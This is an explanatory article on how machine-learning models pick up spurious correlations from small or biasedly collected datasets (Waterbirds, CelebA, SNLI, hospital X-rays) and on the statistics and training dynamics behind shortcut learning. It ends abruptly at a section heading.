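# Spurious correlations learned from small datasets, and how far explanation methods catch them

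## Spurious correlations and the terms needed to discuss them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a correlation between the answer a model should give and a property of the data that is not what the task is about. For example, a program might have to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds (such as ducks, gulls and pelicans) and landbirds (all others). Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so a program that checks only for water will get most of the pictures right, but it will label a gull in a forest as a landbird.

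Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created this situation deliberately in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photos in an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had a water background and 95% of the landbirds had a land background. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, became a popular benchmark, and researchers still use it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares methods on it and on a version with corrected labels.

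### Training, testing and shortcuts

A Waterbirds model learns from 4,795 images, called its training set. Each image has a label, the answer the model should produce, which is either "waterbird" or "landbird". A feature is any property of the input that might bear on the answer, from the colour of one patch of pixels to the shape of a beak. A modern neural network learns to extract features from the pixels during training, without being given a list of them.

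Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The model has a large set of adjustable numbers, written θ. For each training image x with label y, a loss function ℓ gives a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. Training then looks for the θ with the lowest average penalty over all n examples:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

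This formula doesn't refer to birds or backgrounds, so training can settle on any rule that lowers the average penalty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey whose running example is sorting birds, points out that the model receives only images and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

The bird's shape is a core feature because it is related to the label in the way the task intends. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature.

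Developers usually check a model on held-out data, meaning examples that they kept back from training. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, explain that this test assumes the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same source and the same mix. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore score well. If 95% of the held-out birds also have the matching background, a rule that uses only the background scores 95%.

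Spurious correlations become a problem under distribution shift, when the mix of inputs a model receives in use differs from the mix it trained on. If half the waterbirds appear on land and half the landbirds on water, the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. Waterbirds includes this shift by design, with each kind of bird split evenly between the backgrounds in both the validation set (used to choose settings) and the test set. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange the even split because they made the pictures themselves. They note that in a typical application, developers might divide the available data at random, which would carry the skew over into the validation set.

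### Four groups and the scores built on them

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) follows the usual convention of calling landbirds on land and waterbirds on water the majority groups, where the background agrees with the label, and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land the minority groups. The smallest group in the training set, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. That is about 5% of all the waterbirds, so the set must contain roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water. The background therefore disagrees with the label in around 240 of the 4,795 images.

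The table below shows how little those pictures can affect an overall score. It uses invented numbers for a test set of 10,000 images, mixed in roughly the same proportions as the training set.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 7,300 | 7,227 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 2,200 | 2,134 | 97% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 400 | 120 | 30% |
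| Waterbird on land (minority) | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The model gets 9,483 images right, so its average accuracy is 94.8%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure among the groups, is 2%. Average group accuracy, which counts every group equally, is (99 + 97 + 30 + 2) / 4, or 57%. Average accuracy is much higher than both because it weights each group by its share of the images, and waterbirds on land make up only 1%. Raising that group's accuracy from 2% to 100% would raise average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

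Real models can look much like this. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with ERM. After one pass through the training images, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, but its test accuracy was still 60.0% on the worst group, compared with 97.3% on average.

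The "average" accuracy in such results may be a weighted mean rather than the average group accuracy used above. Sagawa and colleagues' 97.3% is a weighted mean. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so they weighted the four group accuracies by the groups' shares in the skewed training set. With one group at 60.0%, the plain mean of the four could not exceed 90%.

Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses too. It is unreliable when the smallest group has few examples, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced their held-out data. If the 1,199 validation images had kept the training mix, about 14 would have shown a waterbird on land, and each would have changed that group's accuracy by about seven points. The measure also depends on how researchers define the groups. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of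 species within a minority group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared, although the definitions of the four groups had not changed.

Another kind of measure tests the dependence directly, by adding the spurious feature to an input and watching the prediction. The spurious score is the share of test inputs whose prediction moves to the associated class, or markedly towards it, when somebody adds the feature. Studies differ on what counts as a move. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, start from inputs that lack the feature and that the model assigns to some other class, and they count those that switch:

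score = P(prediction with the feature = j, given that the prediction without it ≠ j)

where j is the class that went with the feature in training. They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for every feature and class they tried. That leaves a wide band in between with no name.

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) counts an input if the model's probability for the associated class rises by more than one divided by the number of classes, even if the predicted class stays the same. With ten classes, the threshold is 0.1. An image whose probability for the class rises from 0.05 to 0.30 counts under this measure, but it may not count under Adebayo and colleagues' measure, because another class may still have a higher probability. An image that rises from 0.46 to 0.51 and changes predicted class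 counts only under Adebayo and colleagues' measure, so the two scores are not directly comparable. To use either measure, the tester must already have a particular feature in mind and be able to insert it.

### Accidents of the sample and accidents of collection

A chance correlation exists only in the sample drawn. For example, in a set of six photographs, all three waterbirds may happen to face left and all three landbirds right. The correlation fades as more photographs of the same kind are added. Chance correlations are more likely in smaller samples.

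A collection confound comes from how the data was gathered. For example, if every waterbird picture comes from one photographer who signs her work in the corner, the signature will correlate with the waterbird label. Ten thousand more pictures from the same sources will have the same correlation, and only pictures gathered in some other way will break it.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious relationship as one that is "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". Bell and Wang illustrate the difference with the moon. A link between the moon's phase and air pollution can appear through sampling error, and a new sample corrects it. The link between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night persists in new samples because both depend on the moon's phase.

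Some correlations fit neither heading neatly. Waterbirds spend more of their time near water, so even a perfectly careful collection of photographs would show the correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations "world-induced" and distinguishes them from those that a distorted sampling process creates. Like collection confounds, though, they remain when more data is added.

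A large dataset does not prevent a model from learning a spurious match that persists as more data is collected. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. With ERM, accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, lower than the 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the far smaller Waterbirds. The tasks differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. It can be impossible to tell from one dataset whether a match would persist with more data, since matches that persist and matches that don't can produce the same counts by label and feature.

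### Who decides that a feature is spurious

In a stricter version of Waterbirds, every waterbird would be on water and every landbird on land, so the minority groups would be empty. Sorting by bird and sorting by background would give the same answer for every image, and no analysis of those images and labels could determine which was the intended task. Someone who knows something about birds, or about what the program is for, would have to specify it.

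Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that if the aim were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the correlation with the bird's own features would be spurious. Adebayo and colleagues come to the same view from a medical example. A hospital's tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, however well it predicts age in the data, and judging whether such a correlation is spurious takes domain expertise.

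Formal definitions do not avoid this problem. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. In the Waterbirds training set, however, the background predicts the label 95% of the time, so "non-predictive" must refer to an intended relation outside the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects such definitions because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Its own definition starts from a set of features "considered relevant" to the task, which makes the judgement explicit.

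An older criterion from statistics counts a correlation as spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more used other criteria, such as whether the correlation would fail to generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), might do harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53). A paper could be counted under several of these. The criteria can conflict. For example, the brightness of the night does not cause the tides, but a model might predict the tides fairly well from it, which would probably be enough for someone who only wants a forecast.

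Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and the conditions of use, and the training data alone cannot supply either. Once somebody has fixed both, it is a factual matter whether the feature will keep its connection with the label under those conditions. Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" therefore goes a little too far if it suggests that every judgment of spuriousness is equally valid.

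### Clever Hans, and the hope placed in explanations

A model that follows a shortcut is also called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs* recounts that the horse seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was reacting to slight, unintended movements of the people around it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to models that get the right answer from an artefact of their training data.

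The horse's answers were correct, so counting correct answers could not show how it reached them. Accuracy on held-out data has the same limit when those data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. An explanation method tries to identify what a prediction depended on. The result is usually a post hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common form is attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction and often displays the scores as a heat map over the image. These explanations are partial. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that an ideal explanation would lay out the whole causal chain from input to output, and that none was available when they wrote.

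Heat maps are still appealing because they might differ between two bird classifiers with the same accuracy, with high scores on the bird for one and on the waves for the other. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires counterexamples, such as pictures of waterbirds on land, whereas an attribution method can run on any ordinary picture of a duck on a pond, and a small dataset may contain only ordinary pictures. The method exposes a shortcut only if its scores reflect what the model computes and the person reading the map recognises that the highlighted part should not matter.

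## How limited data produces accidental correlations

An image has thousands of measurable properties, and most have nothing to do with the label. In a small dataset, a few of the unrelated ones will closely match the label by chance. Small datasets are also prone to confounds from how the data was collected.

### Luck among many features

Suppose a dataset has 20 bird photographs, and some irrelevant property, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than average, independently has a 50% chance of agreeing with the label in each one. The 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of agreement and disagreement are then equally likely. One pattern has no disagreements, 20 have exactly one, and 190 have exactly two. The property therefore agrees with the label on at least 18 photographs with probability 211/1,048,576, or about 0.0002.

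That is very unlikely for any one property, but among 10,000 independent properties, about two will do it on average, and the probability that at least one does is about 0.87. A property that disagrees with the label on 18 photographs is just as useful, because a program can reverse it. Counting those doubles the expected number to four.

The average of two holds even if the properties depend on each other, but the 0.87 does not. Neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together, so accidental matches cluster in real photographs. One dataset may have a patch of matching pixels while another has none.

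In a dataset of only 20 photographs, the feature that best matches the labels is often irrelevant, because a relevant feature can easily match fewer labels than one that matches by chance. If beak shape indicates the right label 80% of the time in the long run, the probability that it does so for at least 18 of the 20 is only about 0.21.

With 100 photographs, an irrelevant property almost never matches the label this closely by chance. Out of 10,000 such properties, the expected number that agree with the label on at least 90 photographs is about 0.00000000000015. The two closest matches will agree on about 68.

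### The largest accidental correlation

Many features are quantities, such as average brightness, rather than yes-or-no properties. The usual measure of a match is then the sample correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero for unrelated quantities. Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, give an approximation for the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, that any of p irrelevant features will have with the outcome in a sample of n examples:

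largest correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

For 10,000 features, this is about 0.61 with 50 examples and 0.06 with 5,000. The formula assumes that the features and the outcome are independent and normally distributed, and that ln p is small compared with √n. The last assumption fails at n = 50, where ln p is 9.2 and √n is 7.1, so the formula gives too high a value.

According to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), the exact distribution for a single feature is known when the two quantities are independent and normal. Their squared correlation follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2) distribution. The last column of the table below, calculated from this distribution, shows the value that the largest of 10,000 correlations has a 50% chance of exceeding. The second column is for coin-flip properties like the bright pixel.

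| Examples | Agreement reached by about two properties in 10,000 | Largest correlation, approximate formula | Largest correlation, median from the exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 76% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 68% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 52.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The number of examples matters much more than the number of features, p, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of p. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises the largest correlation by about 22%, and 50% more examples cancel that increase.

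An accidental correlation can also cause a procedure to overlook a variable that has a real effect. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the outcome is 2X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus random noise, and an irrelevant variable, X₉, happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise. A procedure that picks variables by how well they fit may then choose X₉ ahead of X₂. They propose splitting the data at random, choosing the variables on one half and estimating their effects on the other. A variable that matched the noise in the first half is very unlikely to match it again in the second. Similarly, a pixel that agreed with 18 of 20 labels by luck should agree with about ten of the next 20.

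Models usually combine features, and a combination can fit noise even better than a single feature can. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, illustrate this by predicting the activity of one gene from 47,292 other gene-activity measurements in 90 people. The LASSO, a standard selection method, chose 25 of these measurements, and a regression on the 25 gave fitted values that had a 0.92 correlation with the observed ones. They argue that this figure should be compared with the best correlation that any 25 of the 47,292 measurements could reach with pure noise in a sample of 90, rather than with zero. They also warn that the theory needs distributions with light tails, so data with many extreme values may behave differently.

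Brain imaging studies often have many features and few subjects. *Latent Similarity Identifies Important Functional Connections for Phenotype Prediction* (Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 272 papers in which the median MRI study from 2017 and 2018 had 23 or 24 subjects. Samples are small partly because each subject costs $500 to $1,000. If a scan produced 10,000 independent measurements, the largest accidental correlation with a given trait among 23 people would typically be about 0.73. Measurements from one brain are far from independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a correlation of 0.6 in such a study would still be weak evidence.

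### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians met the same problem in regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. In 1983, David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as the outcome and used the other 50 to predict it. With half as many predictors as observations, a regression on pure noise accounts for about half of the variation in the outcome, and about 5% of the predictors pass a significance test at the 5% level. If an analyst keeps the promising predictors and refits the model, the evidence for it will look strong because the second round of tests doesn't account for the selection. Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods gives "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". The result is now called Freedman's paradox.

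Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 40 observations and 20 noise variables. They chose variables by stepwise selection, which adds and removes them according to significance tests. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect, here zero, 95% of the time. For the variables that the procedure kept, the intervals contained zero only 41.9% of the time. A stricter threshold lets in fewer noise variables, but at the 5% level the figure falls to 0%, because a variable then stays in the model only if its interval excludes zero.

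Selection distorts real effects too. When Lukacs and colleagues included a variable with a true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate in the models that kept it was 0.168, because the procedure tended to keep it only when chance had exaggerated its effect. Averaging over all possible models worked better, giving an average estimate of 0.031 for the same variable and, for the noise variables, intervals that contained zero about 95% of the time. They attribute the problem to choosing one best model on a small sample, whatever the method. Ordinary classifier training also ends with one best-fitting model, so there is no obvious reason it would avoid this problem.

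### Biased collection

Confounds introduced by how data is collected persist as a dataset grows, unlike the chance matches above. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show why in *Competency Problems*, using a simple model of how people build language datasets.

Suppose someone is collecting film reviews from a pool in which the word "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. The collector keeps every positive review that contains the word, but on meeting a negative one throws it back with probability r. For every positive review with "amazing" in the dataset, there will be on average 1 − r negative ones. The share of reviews with the word that are positive is therefore

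1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This share is 50% when r = 0, 52.6% when r = 0.1, and 100% when r = 1. The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting more reviews in the same way does not change the share. Gardner and colleagues use the model as a rough description of the result of many biases, such as instructions that prompt crowdworkers to use certain words. They do not claim that people literally follow the model.

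They then ask when such a bias becomes statistically significant. If n reviews contain the word and a share p̂ of them are positive, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

For a slight bias of r = 0.1, z is about 0.5 on average when n = 100 and about 5.3 when n = 10,000. The threshold has to be strict because a dataset has thousands of words to test. For 28,000 words at the 1% level, z must exceed about 5, so the bias reaches significance only in the larger dataset. Since human collectors will always have some bias, the probability of finding a statistically significant spurious correlation rises with the size of the dataset.

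This pattern appears in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many single words had a significant correlation with one of the labels, such as "nobody" with contradiction. There were many fewer of these words in a random sample of 24% of the data.

The share is 52.6% in both cases, so the larger dataset is no more biased. It only provides more evidence of the bias. With 100 reviews, chance alone moves the share by about five percentage points in either direction, which hides a bias of 2.6 points. Finding no confounds in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

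Models can pick up these slight biases. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly correlated with that label in the data than for words with little correlation. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. They attributed the smaller difference to the smaller dataset, but the two tests also used different models, and a single word is a very unnatural input for either.

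A more basic objection concerns which correlations count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues assume that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse a word's meaning. Eisenstein (2022) disagrees in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Reviewers elsewhere might well dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that words will correlate with the label even without biased data collection, unless negated and plain phrases balance exactly.

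*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it but do not determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The number of significant words in SNLI therefore does not measure how many confounds it has. The argument about biased collection still holds. If a collector discards some of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones in the dataset will be higher than the true share, and collecting more reviews in the same way will not correct it.

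### The limits of balancing

One response is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues, in reply to Gardner and colleagues, that this cannot remove every spurious correlation. In its toy training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

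The natural next step is to balance pairs of words as well. In the toy set, that would mean adding an example with the opposite label for every pair, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would do the same to any text dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones.

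They also doubt that full balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this can make a sensible guess when a text doesn't mention the reaction. A model trained on a dataset in which half the recipients are unhappy would not learn this. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers may want to keep out of a model even when the data supports them.

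They also cite the history of datasets such as HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning built by filtering out examples that were easy for existing models. Accuracy on it then rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. They take this as a sign that larger models learn subtler correlations, although some of the gain may have come from models being better at the task itself.

The argument is strongest against trying to remove every correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and a developer who already knows about one confound, such as the background in Waterbirds, can balance for that alone. In a small dataset, however, balancing by deleting examples can create new chance correlations. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so equal groups would keep only 224 of the 4,795. By the formula above,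 the largest accidental correlation among 10,000 other features would then rise from about 0.06 to 0.29.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest other approaches, including training data with more varied contexts and models that can decline to answer. They also propose taking a model already trained on a large body of text and giving it only a few examples of the task, though they acknowledge that those examples may bring spurious correlations of their own.

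### Many images, few sources

A dataset might contain 10,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, one that mostly treats patients with a lung disease and one that mostly screens healthy people. This is a large sample for features that vary from patient to patient, but the sample size is only two for features that vary only between hospitals, such as the position of a printed tag or the contrast setting of the scanner.

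The coin-flip calculation also applies to hospitals instead of photographs. If a hospital-wide feature is present or absent at random, two hospitals will differ on it half the time, and the feature will then predict the disease as well as the hospital's name would. With 20 hospitals, ten of each type, a feature would have to match the type of at least 18 to be nearly as misleading, and the probability of that is again 0.0002.

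Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study this way of counting in theory. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital. The learner sees data from domains drawn at random from a larger population and must find a rule whose error stays below a threshold τ on nearly all the domains in that population. Domain sample complexity is their term for the number of domains, rather than data points, that the learner needs.

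They show that the number of domains needed depends on how freely the learner can fit the peculiarities of individual domains. If, for every way of dividing a set of hospitals into two parts, some available rule has error below τ − α on the first part and above τ on the second, for a chosen margin α, then the learner can fit any selection of these hospitals and fail on the others. The size of the largest such set is called the domain shattering dimension, and it determines the number of domains needed up to logarithmic factors. For hospitals that closely resemble each other, this dimension is 1. In general, it is at most a constant times d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the available rules are.

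The theory assumes that some rule performs reasonably well in every domain and that the sampled domains are chosen at random. Hospitals that volunteer for a study are not a random sample, so the results do not give developers a number they can apply directly. The results still support treating the number of independent sources as the effective sample size for any feature that varies only between sources.

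Small datasets are prone to confounds as well as chance correlations, partly because they usually come from few sources and partly because they contain few examples where the confound and the label disagree. If a confound agrees with the label 95% of the time, a dataset of 1,000 images will have about 50 exceptions, but a dataset of 20 will have one on average and about a 36% chance of having none. With no exceptions, the confound looks like a perfect predictor. With one or two, a large network may just memorise them.

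Orlichenko and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in brain imaging, where confounds such as scanner motion may do more harm in small cohorts. They simulated 40 training subjects with 10,000 features each. A thousand features had a real correlation with the outcome in every subject, and another thousand in only half. Their method, which compares subjects with each other, made better predictions than two standard alternatives.

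### What more data cures

Collecting more data of the same kind weakens chance correlations. Halving the largest of them takes four times as many examples, by the square-root formula. More data also includes more exceptions to an imperfect confound, but the proportion of exceptions stays the same.

Developers need X-rays from other hospitals, or X-rays collected differently from the same two hospitals, to weaken the hospital confound. If each hospital supplied X-rays from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the position of the tag would no longer predict the disease. If that is impossible, a hundred X-rays from each of ten new hospitals will weaken the correlation between the tag's position and the disease more than another thousand from the original two.

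Adding data sources helps only if their biases differ. Gardner and colleagues make this point about the people who write examples for language datasets. As more writers join, each writer's habits matter less, but a bias they all share, for instance from reading the same instructions, remains. Likewise, if every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the look of a portable X-ray will correlate with severe disease in every hospital's data. Breaking that correlation would require portable X-rays of healthier patients, which no hospital produces in its normal work.

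## Why training relies on the accidental feature

A spurious feature does no harm unless the model uses it. A model could recognize a duck in a photograph by its bill or by the pond it is on. Training often produces a model that relies on the pond, even when the bill predicts the labels just as well.

### Many models fit a small dataset

Suppose each of 20 bird photographs has two scores. The shape score is +1 if the bird is shaped like a waterbird and −1 if it isn't. The background score is +1 for water and −1 for land. In these 20 photographs, both scores match the label every time. A very simple model computes

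a × (shape score) + b ×

and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. Any positive a and b will give 20 correct answers. For a gull in a forest, however, the result is a − b. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 gets the gull right, and a model with those values swapped gets it wrong.

Researchers call this underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that it is a general problem. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarizes their finding that, in many areas of machine learning, models that perform equally well in training diverge on the data they receive in use.

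More models fit a small dataset than a large one. One photograph of a gull in a forest would rule out every model above in which b is at least as large as a, but a set of 20 photographs may not include one. The training procedure then determines which of the fitting models is learned. Its tendency to arrive at some of them rather than others is called its inductive bias.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to fit, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured it on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. In one test, a single threshold on one feature separated the two classes. Along each of the other 249 features, the classes alternated in bands, so separating them took several thresholds. The networks learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training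 method, which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time.

The trained networks used only the simple feature. Randomising it reduced their performance to guessing, while randomising all 249 complex features made no difference.

This is an extreme case because the simple feature never failed. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that when simple features predicted the label for only some examples, networks still used the complex ones. In Waterbirds, the background fails to predict the label for 5% of the images, so simplicity bias does not imply that a model will ignore the bird completely.

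*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines a network as biased towards simplicity if its output depends almost entirely on a few weighted sums of the input values. The paper proves that when one such sum can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on that sum, however many complex features are available. Networks trained on Waterbirds also depended on only a few sums, but that result alone does not establish whether the sums describe the background or the bird.

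The simplest feature is sometimes the genuine one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits, varied its brightness, and compared SGD with Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and Muon did better.

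### How the preferred feature changes with dataset size

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that deals with small datasets directly. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly. For a model p and N training examples, the expected cost, leaving out a term that is the same for every model, is

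cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. With few examples, L(p) dominates and a simple model wins. With many, D(p) dominates and an accurate one wins.

Suppose a rule based on the bird's shape is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on the background. If the background rule is right 95% of the time, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the shape rule needs fewer bits in total once there are more than about 3,500 photographs. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 12,400. If the background rule is always right, the shape rule never needs fewer bits.

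More data can also make a model less reliable. Marty and colleagues consider data from several sources, each with its own complicated peculiarities. A model that uses these to recognise the source may predict the training labels better than one that uses only core features, but it may fail on a new source. Learning the peculiarities is worthwhile only once the dataset is large. There may therefore be an intermediate range of dataset sizes in which the model relies on the core feature, because there is too much data for the simple shortcut to be the better choice and too little for the complicated one.

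Experiments tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a spurious colour and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. However, real networks are not ideal compressors, and nobody knows the description lengths for a real task in advance. The theory also averages over all datasets of a given size, so it covers confounds from how the data were collected, but not a pixel that happens to match 18 of 20 labels in one dataset.

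### Memorizing the exceptions

A model can fit training examples that contradict its shortcut by memorizing them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in overparameterized models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020).

Upweighting is meant to protect minority groups by dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. In upweighted networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, worst-group test error rose from 25.6% at the smallest width to over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image, although average error improved. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training image did no better than 42.4%. Without upweighting, worst-group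 error was high at every size.

The large models classified every minority image in the training set correctly but misclassified many new ones. They had fitted those training images using patterns that did not generalise, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorizing.

To find out when this happens, they generated data with known properties. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. It has 100 core features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ²_core, and 100 spurious features, drawn from one with mean a and variance σ²_spu. Two quantities turn out to matter:

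majority fraction = share of examples in which a = y

spurious-to-core information ratio = σ²_core / σ²_spu

A higher ratio means the spurious features indicate the attribute *a* more clearly than the core features indicate the label *y*. The standard setting had 3,000 examples, a majority fraction of 0.9, σ²_core = 100 and σ²_spu = 1. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

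Their explanation is that large models tend to settle on the solution that requires the least memorizing. A rough count for this setting shows why this favours the spurious features. The average of the 100 core features has variance 1, so its sign differs from the label in about 16% of examples. A model that used only this average would have to memorize about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The sign of the average of the spurious features almost always matches the spurious attribute *a*, so a model that used it would have to memorize only the 300 minority examples. The table repeats the count for other settings.

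| Majority fraction | Spurious-to-core ratio | To memorize when using spurious features | To memorize when using core features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 300 | 476 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 681 | 476 |

The simulations roughly match this count. Large models stopped doing worse than small ones when the groups were balanced, and small models did better only when the ratio was at least 1. The count is crude, though, because a trained model can combine both kinds of feature.

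Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the argument for a linear model with many pure noise features. Each training example has its own nearly unique pattern of noise, so the model can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern without affecting its other predictions. Training favours the solution with the smallest total squared weight, and every memorized example adds to that total. The total grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisy core feature.

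The proof also explains why upweighting fails in large models. Once a model can fit every example, weighted and unweighted training lead to the same solution. Removing majority examples works better because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorize. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model.

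The theorem applies only to datasets of at least 200,100 examples, because it requires at least 100 minority examples that make up no more than one example in 2,001. The counting argument could apply at any size. In a set of 20 photographs, a pixel that matches 18 labels by luck leaves two to memorize, while a beak feature that is right 80% of the time leaves about four. But if the beak feature were always right, it would leave nothing to memorize, and only something like simplicity bias could explain a preference for the pixel.

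### One to three marked images

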